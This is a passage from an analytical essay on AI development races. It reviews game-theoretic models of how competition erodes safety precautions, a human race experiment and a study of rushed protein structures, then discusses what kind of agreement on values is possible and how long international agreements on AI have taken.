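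But the promise doesn't have to depend on everyone. A developer could offer to pause if every rival within a year of it also pauses, and to resume if a company that hasn't paused comes that close. If the one company that refuses is three years behind, the others can pause for about two years before it comes within a year of them. But if that company is among the leaders, rewording the promise won't solve the problem, and premise 2 still holds.

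### Is it really a race?

Grace thinks that people are too quick to accept that AI is an arms race. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argued that people who fear a ruinous machine could try to stop anyone from building one, at least while it is unclear how dangerous such machines would be, instead of trying to build a better one first. Her 2023 essay in *Time* added that, unlike in an ordinary arms race, the winner may be the AI itself. She compared developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by stepping carefully, but one of them decides to sprint, reasoning that someone less careful might sprint anyway.

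Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that even if AI companies are racing, their situation may not reward it. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Whether the situation rewards racing matters because people use the supposed race to justify imposing great risks on others. They also use it to justify giving up on coordination, on the grounds that rivals have too much to gain from racing ever to stop.

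She is right that rivals' haste does not prove that nothing could slow them. Developers who race only because they expect others to are in an assurance game, and better information could change what they do. But whether racing is a mistake for a particular developer depends on how much danger its own racing adds. With the payoffs in the table, racing against a rival that slows down is a mistake if it brings more than a 25% chance of disaster. If the rival is already racing, everyone is already in danger, and holding back avoids only the risk that a second racer would add. If the rival's racing creates a 30% risk, joining in is a mistake only if it raises the total risk above 65%.

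Racing can also benefit a developer while doing much more harm to others. If a developer races alone and creates a 20% chance of disaster, it raises its own expected payoff from 3 to 3.2 and lowers its rival's from 3 to 0.8. The table leaves out everyone else. Gan's companies are in a similar position, since each bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds. When they race, they get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen for their joint benefit would stretch that period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%.

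Grace accepts that developers' incentives can differ from society's. She wrote in Time that most people may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune might. Telling such developers that the race is bad for humanity would not remove their reasons to race, though rules or payments that changed their incentives might.

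## How racing lowers precautions

In the last section, a developer that raced accepted a fixed cut in safety. Real developers choose how many precautions to drop, and their choice depends on how many they expect their rivals to drop. This matters for premise 4, which requires the careful group to finish first with a system that is safe enough. In the five-year example, the group had a 0.7 chance of avoiding disaster if it built at once, whatever its rivals did. That figure is too high if competition leads the group to drop precautions.

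Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this choice, and several later models extend it.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Each of n teams has a capability c at building AI, a random number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ (mu). Each team also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first. The winner's system then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

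A team that raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.5 makes its system less likely to cause a disaster but lowers its score by 0.1. How much this reduces its chance of winning depends on µ. If µ is 10, two teams typically differ in capability by about 3, and dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score. If µ is 0.1, a team can overtake almost any rival with a small cut in safety.

A team gets 1 if its own system works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's system works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. The figures below are all for e = 1, where a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. In the model, lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous.

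The simplest case is when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers at the time were close to this position, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Since the teams know equally little, they all choose the same level of precautions, s, and each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of finishing first.

Suppose one team now cuts its safety by 0.01. The cut changes the result only if the team would otherwise have lost by less than 0.01, and the chance of that is 0.01/µ. Turning a loss into a win is worth se, because the team's own victory is worth s and the rival's would have been worth s(1 − e). The expected gain is therefore 0.01 × se/µ. The cost arises only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, and its system is then 0.01 more likely to fail. The expected cost is 0.01/n. Teams stop cutting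 when the gain and the cost are equal:

se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

If this comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

When there are two teams and µ and e are both 1, s is 0.5. At full safety, a team that cut s by 0.01 would gain 0.01 and lose 0.005, so each team cuts. The cutting stops at 0.5, where the gain has also fallen to 0.005. The chance of disaster is then 0.5. With five teams, s falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 0.8, because each team wins only one time in five and so seldom suffers from its own carelessness.

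If two teams both take full precautions, each has a half chance of finishing first with a working system. If both lower their precautions to s = 0.5, each still finishes first half the time, but its system then works only half the time, so its chance of success falls to a quarter. Both teams have given up safety, and neither is more likely to finish first.

### Why more information can raise the risk

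Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. If there are two teams, µ and e are 1, and both teams follow the rule s = kc for some number k, then a team with capability c beats its rival with probability c. Each extra unit of capability raises a team's score by 1 − k, so cutting safety by 0.01 lets a team beat rivals up to 0.01/(1 − k) more capable than those it could beat before. The gain from winning more often is kc times that amount, and the loss from being less safe when it wins is 0.01 × c. The two are equal when k is 0.5.

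Even a team with the highest possible capability therefore takes only half of full precautions, and every other team takes fewer. The more capable of two teams has an average capability of 2/3, so its average safety is 1/3 and the chance of disaster is 0.67. With five teams, the rule becomes s = c/5 and the chance of disaster rises to 0.83.

In the first case, each team had to consider that it might be strong and that its own precautions might matter. A team that knows it is weak knows it will rarely win, so it risks little by cutting safety. Stronger teams expect this and have to cut safety too.

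If all the teams know everyone's capability, the leader only has to stay ahead of the runner-up. The runner-up can raise its score by dropping every precaution, so a leader that is ahead by 0.2 in capability can stay ahead only with a safety level of 0.2 or less. At enmity 1, the leader's safety equals its lead. The average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five, which gives the same chances of disaster as before, 0.67 and 0.83.

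Those equal averages hide a large difference between races. If the two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the chance of disaster is 0.6 when each knows only its own and 0.9 when both know both. If the capabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the figures are 0.55 and 0.3. Knowing a rival's strength makes close races more dangerous and lopsided races safer, and when µ and e are both 1 the two effects happen to cancel. (The game is then equivalent to an auction in which teams bid by giving up safety, and the averages match for the same reason that sealed bids and open bidding bring a seller the same average price.)

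For larger values of µ they no longer cancel. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster at enmity 1:

| µ | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

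When µ is 4 and each of two teams knows only its own capability, the winner takes risks only if both teams are fairly weak. When both capabilities are public, the winner takes risks whenever the other team is close, which is more common. Adding teams raises the risk throughout the table, but it can lower the risk at very high µ. If µ is 10 and teams know only their own capabilities, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak.

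The dangerous knowledge in this model is about rivals' capabilities, so these results do not necessarily count against the inspectors and shared findings of the last section. An inspector who reports only whether a rival is keeping its safety promises would not reveal how capable the rival is, and could make it easier for both sides to hold back. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

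### What it costs to insist on full precautions

Under Premise 4, the careful group must win such a race without cutting its own precautions. If it keeps s = 1 while its only rival chooses 0.5, it finishes first only if its capability lead exceeds 0.5. When µ is 1 and neither side is known to be stronger, the chance of that is one in eight. The group's refusal to cut precautions also does little to protect everyone else, since it lowers the chance of disaster only from 0.50 to 0.44.

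The result is very different if the rival knows beforehand that the group will not cut its precautions. Armstrong and colleagues did not consider this case, but the result follows from their assumptions. Against a group committed to s = 1, a rival with safety s wins with probability 1 − s²/2. The rival wants to maximise its chance of both winning and succeeding, s(1 − s²/2), so its best choice is s = 0.82. It can take more precautions because it no longer needs deep cuts to have a good chance of winning. The chance of disaster is then 0.12. The group has a 0.33 chance of finishing first with a working system, compared with 0.25 if it had cut its precautions along with its rival.

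If both sides know each other's capabilities, a group committed to s = 1 never wins when µ is 1, because the rival can always reduce its safety just enough to pass it. But the rival only has to reduce its safety by the size of the group's lead, and not at all if the group is behind. On these assumptions, the group's commitment lowers the chance of disaster from 0.67 to 0.17.

This works only if the rival takes the danger seriously and believes the promise. A rival that thought precautions were pointless would set s near 0 whatever the group did. When µ is 1, the group could then almost never win while taking full precautions.

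A group with a known lead can take some precautions and still win. Aschenbrenner, as discussed earlier, suggested using part of a lead to get safety right. In the public-information case at enmity 1, a group that is 0.3 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. A modest lead may therefore be enough to win but not to make the system safe enough.

The model omits luck, since the highest score always wins. It also assumes that every team judges the danger correctly, chooses its precautions once and never learns from a near miss. No team can fund research that makes precautions less burdensome, and none can stay out of the race, so somebody always builds the system. Nobody knows what µ would be for AI, so the table is better evidence of which factors raise or lower the danger of a race than of how dangerous the actual race is.

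### What later models change

#### Luck, and losers who can also cause a disaster

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the same set-up for two states but adds luck. A state whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the *decisiveness* of the race. When m is 5, for example, a state that is ahead by 0.2 wins 73% of the time. As m grows, the leading state's chance of winning approaches 100%, as in the original model.

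More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety does more to improve a state's chances of winning. For two states where neither knows its own or the other's capability, and µ and e are both 1, the paper's formula gives a 0.50 chance of disaster in a fully decisive race and 0.31 in a less decisive one where m is 5. When m is below about 2.4, both states take full precautions.

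Luck also changes how information affects safety. When capabilities become public, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when the race is highly decisive. They also recall that ignorance can cause haste, as when American uncertainty about Germany's progress helped drive the Manhattan Project. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

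So it matters a lot how decisive the AI race is, but nobody has measured this. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, because developers then know how effort turns into results. This fits the AI industry, where developers improve systems mostly by enlarging and refining the previous generation. It would fit less well if the last step to a very powerful system needed a new idea, which a smaller team might find first.

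In a version of the model where the loser's precautions also affect safety, the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's share of that influence grows, because each side relies partly on the other's precautions and has less reason to take its own. This version is probably closer to the situation of AI companies, since a company in second place also runs powerful systems that could go wrong.

#### Waiting until the technology is safer

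Competitors may also be able to wait until they understand a technology better. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled two states that gain knowledge over time and decide in each period whether to deploy a risky technology. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is too weak to have much chance, it does not deploy a risky version unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the gap is small, the lagging state deploys a risky version without catching up, and the shared risk would fall if it did catch up. So a careful group with a narrow lead over a hostile rival may face more danger than one with no lead.

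Safety research can also backfire in this model. If states have been avoiding the riskiest versions of a technology, making those versions somewhat safer can tempt states to use them, which cancels part of the benefit or even raises the total risk. This is a problem for Karnofsky's suggestion that a careful developer share its safety techniques widely, at least while the techniques are only moderately good.

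Faster safety research may not end a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if risk rises in proportion to how far a firm's development is ahead of safety research, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as development.

#### Short races and long ones

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race as many rounds. Each round brings some income, and whoever finishes first gets a much larger prize. A safe developer advances one step per round. An unsafe one advances faster, say 1.5 steps, and avoids the cost of precautions, but has a probability p of losing everything it has gained. Developers in the model copy others who have done better rather than calculating their best strategy, so successful strategies spread.

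If the race is short, the final prize matters far more than the income along the way. Two unsafe developers finish 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones and keep their winnings with probability 1 − p, so the unsafe pair does better if 1.5(1 − p) is more than 1, which means p is below 0.33.

However, an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so unsafe development can spread even when it leaves everyone worse off. Suppose a developer's opponent is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one, which averages to a quarter. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe opponent and half against an unsafe one, which averages to three quarters, or 0.75 × 1.5(1 − p) after adjusting for its speed and risk. Safe development does better only if p is above 0.78. When p is between 0.33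 and 0.78, all developers would gain if everyone were safe, but most end up unsafe.

Han and colleagues argue that regulation helps in that middle range but could do harm below it, where unsafe development brings the larger average gain. But their measure of welfare counts only the developers' gains. If a disaster could also hurt people outside the industry, it would be hard to justify a 30% risk with the time the companies saved.

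The results change in a long race, where developers depend mainly on the income from each round. Safe strategies then tend to spread, sometimes even when developers would earn more by taking risks. Beliefs about how long the race will last can therefore affect safety. A company convinced that the race will end in two years has more reason to skip precautions than one that expects to sell ordinary products for decades.

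In the original model, all developers compete with one another on equal terms. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, ran the same race on networks in which a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe development was less common under almost all conditions, and they suggest that regulators could influence everyone by concentrating on a small, well-connected minority. The network version may describe the wider AI industry, with its thousands of firms, but the few companies at the frontier nearly all compete directly with each other, so the original model fits them better.

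#### More firms, less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to bring disaster when it does.

When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. As Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

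Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms there are. When there are few, extra resources can make disaster less likely, because firms spend some of them on safety. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, extra resources make disaster more likely. Limiting computing power could therefore reduce the risk in an industry with many firms but raise it in one with few.

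Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a firm that can credibly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety should lead its competitors to slow down too. A believable promise had a similar effect in the two-team race above, although the models are otherwise quite different. A careful group can therefore help without winning, but only if its commitment is hard to reverse. The researchers suggest that a government project that puts safety ahead of speed could have a similar effect on private firms.

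### An experiment with human players

The developers in these models follow rules that a theorist chose. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people in a similar race. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. When it ended, the player who was ahead won 100 points, worth £2, or the two split the prize if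 they were level.

Only the winner could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

A player in this game gains by being slightly less careful than the other. In a race of nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins outright and earns about 110 points, with only a 10% chance of losing those points even when the maximum chance of loss is 90%. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model face much the same incentive.

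Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's taste for risk, measured by which of six gambles they picked, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. On average, participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels of maximum risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they did so.

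Members of the group with a maximum risk of 10% chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference between the groups is statistically significant in a direct comparison, but not after adjusting for participants' backgrounds and earlier moves. The lower risk may not explain the difference, because the 10% group was also added to the study later and was 69% South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

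After the registered predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people responded to their opponents' choices. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. People who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than people who were ahead, and those who began with Unsafe tended to choose it again later.

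The result about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is fragile. It appears mainly after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, and it is statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). By contrast, the estimates for people who had just chosen Unsafe themselves suggest that they were more likely to choose it again if they were ahead.

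The response to opponents is better supported, though still uncertain. The preregistered type of analysis allows for some pairs being more inclined towards Unsafe throughout. It gives an estimate less than half as large, which narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). Two players who both drift towards Unsafe can look as if they are copying each other. Fernández Domingos and Han accept that their figures describe associations and do not show that one player's move caused the next.

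They also simulated a population of players using four simple strategies. Always choosing Unsafe did best when the maximum risk was 10%. At 60%, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90% it was to start with Safe and then copy. The simulation came closest to people's real choices when it included a lot of random behaviour, so it offers one possible explanation but doesn't rule out others.

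The players in this experiment had a few pounds at stake for about twenty minutes, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. An AI company has engineers to assess the danger and regulators to answer to, and its mistakes may harm everyone. The experiment gives some reason to think that people in a race pay more attention to their rivals than to the stated risk, but it doesn't show how many precautions a real company would drop. Language models are not a good substitute for human players, because in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), frontier models in the same kind of race followed more extreme policies than people did.

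### What racing did to the quality of science

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. They have raced each other for decades, since the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, keeps unusually good records of the results and scores each structure on objective measures, such as how fine a detail the experiment could resolve. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used this archive to test whether competition makes scientists less careful.

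They first estimated how important each structure looked before anyone solved it, using what scientists already knew about the protein to predict how many citations the structure would receive. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. Teams were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to race to solve the promising structures. Teams also finished those structures more than two months faster, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

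Those figures also imply that most of the promising structures were not in a race identifiable in the data. Much of the haste must have come from scientists who feared a rival without knowing whether there was one.

Hill and Stein checked whether quality might be lower for important proteins because they are harder to study, rather than because of racing. Controlling for complexity made little difference to the results. They also looked at structural-genomics groups, which are publicly funded to fill gaps in the archive. Being first matters less to these groups, because only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. If difficulty were the explanation, quality should fall just as steeply with importance in these groups, but it falls more steeply among the scientists who compete for credit.

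In a separate survey experiment, Hill and Stein randomly varied how much competition researchers in several fields believed a project faced. Those who believed it was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks. Together with the comparison between groups, this is strong evidence that competition itself lowers care, and stronger evidence than the race experiment provides.

Later teams made up most of the lost quality, usually by running a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that improving rushed structures has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, assuming each replication costs $120,000.

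AI companies share the conditions that produced these results. Being first brings a large reward, rivals cannot fully see each other's progress, and more time would allow more checking. Some differences suggest that racing could do more damage in AI. Another team can repeat a rushed protein experiment, but losing control of an AI system may be permanent. Anyone can also look up the quality of a protein structure, but there is no agreed score for the safety of an AI system, so outsiders are less likely to notice if a company cuts precautions. On the other hand, a company that releases a faulty product may lose customers or face lawsuits, so it has reasons to be careful that a scientist rushing to publish may not have.

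The structural-genomics groups used similar methods to others in their field but were more careful with important structures because they had less to gain from publishing first. This suggests that a careful group should also pay attention to how it rewards its staff. An AI developer that pays and promotes people for beating rivals to a release is likely to lose some of its caution, even if its founders meant to keep it.

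## What agreement on values would mean and whether it can come later

If wide agreement on values could come soon, a careful group would have a strong reason to stay out of the race, because competition tends to weaken a developer's precautions. Premise 3 is that rivals will finish before such agreement is reached. Whether that is true depends on what counts as agreement, and a call for "consensus" on AI can mean at least four things.

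### Four kinds of agreement

Suppose forty households share a block of flats and have to decide what to do with the roof. Under *unanimity*, all forty must accept a plan before it goes ahead. Under a *large majority* rule, a plan goes ahead once a set share of households, say 80%, accept it, and it binds the rest. In an *overlapping consensus*, the households accept the same rule for different reasons. They might all agree to keep the roof quiet after ten at night, one because it has a baby and another because its members get up early to pray. Or they might agree only on a *procedure*, such as electing a committee, and accept the committee's decisions, even those they disagree with.

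Averaging people's preferences produces none of these. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that developers mostly train AI models towards people's average preferences, which obscures legitimate differences between them. If half the households want a garden on the roof and half want a car park, the average might be a garden with twenty cars in it, which nobody has agreed to.

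Unanimity among governments is very hard to get. If each of 193 states had an independent 99% chance of accepting a text, all of them would accept it only about 14% of the time.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) applies the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus to AI. Gabriel argued that even a developer who had found the true moral theory probably couldn't persuade everyone of it by evidence and argument, so building it into a powerful system would mean imposing it on people who reject it. He looked instead for principles that people with different beliefs could each accept for their own reasons, and thought human rights were the most promising candidate. Some people support human rights because they hold life sacred, others because they see a contract between citizen and state, and others because these rights have tended to reduce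 suffering.

Human rights also show that widely accepted values can leave important decisions open. Most people accept that nobody should be tortured, but a system given only prohibitions like this would have little guidance on how to divide a health budget. A right to health care would give it more, but fewer people and governments support that right in practice.

Gabriel found a similar problem in codes of AI ethics. A 2019 review of 84 codes found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed over what these words meant and whom they applied to. Two governments can both endorse fairness while one means unbiased procedures and the other means a fair share of the profits. Companies had written more of the codes than any other kind of organisation, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were poorly represented. Gabriel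 concluded that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI might be premature.

He set a demanding standard for such a consensus, including that people should still support the principles after seeing them in practice. A careful group could not meet that standard before building, since nobody can see how principles work in a very powerful system until one exists. It could at most get provisional agreement beforehand, perhaps tested on weaker systems, and would then need to build a system that people could still correct.

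Agreeing on a procedure looks easier because people can leave the outcome open, but the procedure may decide the outcome. Suppose three equal blocs of voters rank three aims for an AI system:

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | end poverty | cure disease | protect nature |
| B | cure disease | protect nature | end poverty |
| C | protect nature | end poverty | cure disease |

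Suppose two of three blocs prefer ending poverty to curing disease, two prefer curing disease to protecting nature, and two prefer protecting nature to ending poverty. If the blocs vote on two aims and then put the winner against the third, the aim they leave until last always wins. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a few mild-looking conditions at once. As Gabriel notes, voting can still give a decision legitimacy that no philosopher's argument could, but people would have to agree on the details of the vote, not just on holding one.

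Writers on AI disagree about how far to trust a fair process. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) argues that the people a system affects should be able to contest, revise, veto or appeal decisions about it, including decisions about the categories it uses. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) favors fixed minimum commitments over a procedural remedy, and would allow for different values only where those commitments are met. Such commitments guard against a fair process that reaches a terrible result, but somebody still has to decide what they are.

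### How much agreement is enough

Suppose a new policy needs the support of 95% of people. Any group larger than 5% can then block a policy that would harm it. But it can also block a treatment for ageing that everyone else wants, if it believes people ought to die at a natural age. A group of 3% can't block either policy, so the other 97% could vote to take its land. Raising the threshold to 99% would let the smaller group protect its land, but would also let it block the treatment.

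No single threshold for agreement can let a few people refuse a harm without also letting a few people block a great benefit. The same society could have one vote fail because of a few stubborn holdouts and another pass even though it harms a few people who can't stop it.

One answer is to require less agreement for stopping something than for doing it. Yudkowsky sketched such a rule for CEV, in which a system would need much wider agreement to steer people towards a particular future than away from one. He came to doubt it later in the same paper, because if every large change needs near-unanimity, people may never manage to replace the rules that the programmers happened to start with.

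Another answer is to give people rights that no vote can remove. The group of 3% would then keep its land without gaining a veto over the treatment. But people would also need a threshold for agreeing on the list of rights. They can't choose the first threshold by vote without already having one, so somebody has to set a rule that nobody voted for. The best threshold also depends on how often voters are mistaken.

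High thresholds for agreement are less attractive when a competitor is also building. A veto protects people best when blocking a change leaves things as they are, as when one household vetoes the plan for a new roof and the block keeps its old one. If a minority vetoes the careful group's aims while others are building, it may get a system designed without any regard for it.

### How long agreement has taken

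The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948, a little under two years after a commission began work on it. Forty-eight states voted for it, eight abstained and none voted against. It is a good example of an overlapping consensus. The philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in the discussions, said that people with violently opposed ideologies agreed on the rights as long as nobody asked them why. But much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote. The declaration was also not legally binding, and the two treaties that turned it into law came into force only in 1976.

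In November 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics that they had commissioned two years earlier. It calls for human oversight and opposes the use of AI for mass surveillance, but governments are free to ignore it. The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, was not a member at the time.

The European Union's AI Act is a binding law that bans a few uses of AI and places duties on others according to their risk. It came into force in August 2024, three years and three months after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. That period does not include the earlier time member states needed to agree to majority voting, which let EU lawmakers settle disputes over the act. The technology still moved faster than the law, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models like those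 behind ChatGPT during the negotiations because the original proposal had none. The act does not cover military uses.

Governments have spent much longer discussing one military use, weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The talks have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The Japan Times (2021) reported that their 2021 review conference ended without progress after eight years of work, and that Japan and the United States were among the countries blocking binding rules.

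An expert group then spent three years on a text. Its chair told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had met formally for 30 days and adopted the text by consensus on 4 September 2026. The text describes the weapons and requires human judgement and control over them. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and major changes at the last minute. Russia welcomed the text but saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and wanted each state to decide for itself what human control involves. So the two countries accept the same words but disagree about what they require, much like those who accepted the ethics codes.

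In August 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that around 100 countries backed the effort at the review conference that November, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that the conference settled on "develop", which left open whether any rules would be binding.

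The U.N. talks are now due to continue until 2028. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of AI, complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) that states had been talking for 14 years. Brazil's ambassador said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy"; Brazil had wanted to start negotiating a treaty.

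Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) blames states that use the consensus rule to prevent progress. The General Assembly can avoid that rule by voting, and 156 states backed a resolution there in late 2025. But as Stop Killer Robots (2025) noted, the resolution asked the members of the convention to finish their text "with a view to future negotiation", which returned the matter to the body where any state can block it. A majority could write a treaty elsewhere, but it would not bind the military powers that refused to join. Advanced AI raises the same difficulty because the countries whose agreement matters most also have the most to lose from strict rules.

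#### Comparing the delays with the forecasts

Forecasts of when AI systems will match people at most intellectual work range from a few years to several decades. In a 2023 survey led by Grace of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Many people at AI companies expect much faster progress.

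The constant rate from the five-year example allows a rough comparison of these forecasts with the time agreement takes. If there is an even chance that some rival finishes within h years, the chance that none has finished after T years is 2^(−T/h). The table shows this chance if work on an agreement starts now and takes as long as each of the earlier agreements did.

| If agreement takes as long as | Years | Rivals' even-chance date is 3 years away | 8 years away | 20 years away |
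|---|---|---|---|---|
| the Universal Declaration or the UNESCO recommendation | 2 | 63% | 84% | 93% |
| the EU AI Act | 3.3 | 47% | 75% | 89% |
| the autonomous weapons talks, if they succeed in 2028 | 15 | 3% | 27% | 59% |
| the binding human rights treaties | 29 | 0.1% | 8% | 37% |

Premise 3 is therefore weak if the group only wants a voluntary statement of principles. It is much stronger if the group wants binding rules that rival military powers accept, unless the rivals are decades from finishing. None of these agreements tried to settle what a very powerful AI system should aim at, which seems harder than anything in the table.

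These are only a few cases, and governments sometimes move faster when they are frightened. They signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, two years after scientists reported a hole over Antarctica. But that was an agreement to stop doing something, and industry could make substitutes. A visible AI accident might lead to a quick ban on one dangerous practice without bringing people closer to a shared view of the future.

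### Working out what people would want

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would let a group build an AI system before people agree on values, because the system would work out what people would want. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instruction, but he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. An AI system using CEV would apply this reasoning to everyone. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed together. It would then act where those wishes agreed.

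Unlike in a vote, a strong and settled wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. If the predictions were too uncertain or contradictory, the system should wait, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess. Yudkowsky also meant CEV only as a starting point. If people on reflection would prefer a different procedure, or no such system at all, CEV should replace itself or stop.

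#### People may not want the same things

Yudkowsky had some reason to expect agreement, since many disputes come from mistaken beliefs, poor reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have. But he didn't show how much disagreement would remain without them. According to *The Specification Trap* (2025), some conflicts between values can't be resolved without giving up something important. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) adds that people may disagree about which facts matter, so learning more facts won't necessarily bring them to agree. Two people could know everything about a proposed dam and still disagree about whether cheap electricity is worth flooding a village.

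If such conflicts are common, people's idealised wishes might overlap on very little, and a system that acted only on the overlap would do very little. The builders could get a more ambitious system by counting only the wishes of a small, like-minded group, which would agree on more, but they would then again be choosing for everyone else.

Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might not want anything coherent. In that case, he thought, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) should fail visibly and safely, and nobody should force it to give an answer. He also thought that a small overlap in values might be enough for emergency help, such as preventing extinction, and that people could decide the rest later. This is a good reply to the charge that CEV would invent a consensus. It is less helpful to a group in a race, which may have used up most of its lead building a system that then does not act.

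#### People may agree on something terrible

The procedure could also work as designed and give an awful answer. Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility that 80% of people would agree, even on reflection, to take away the other 20%'s say. He still refused to write a list of rights into the system, because he expected that if he listed ten, he would get at least three wrong.

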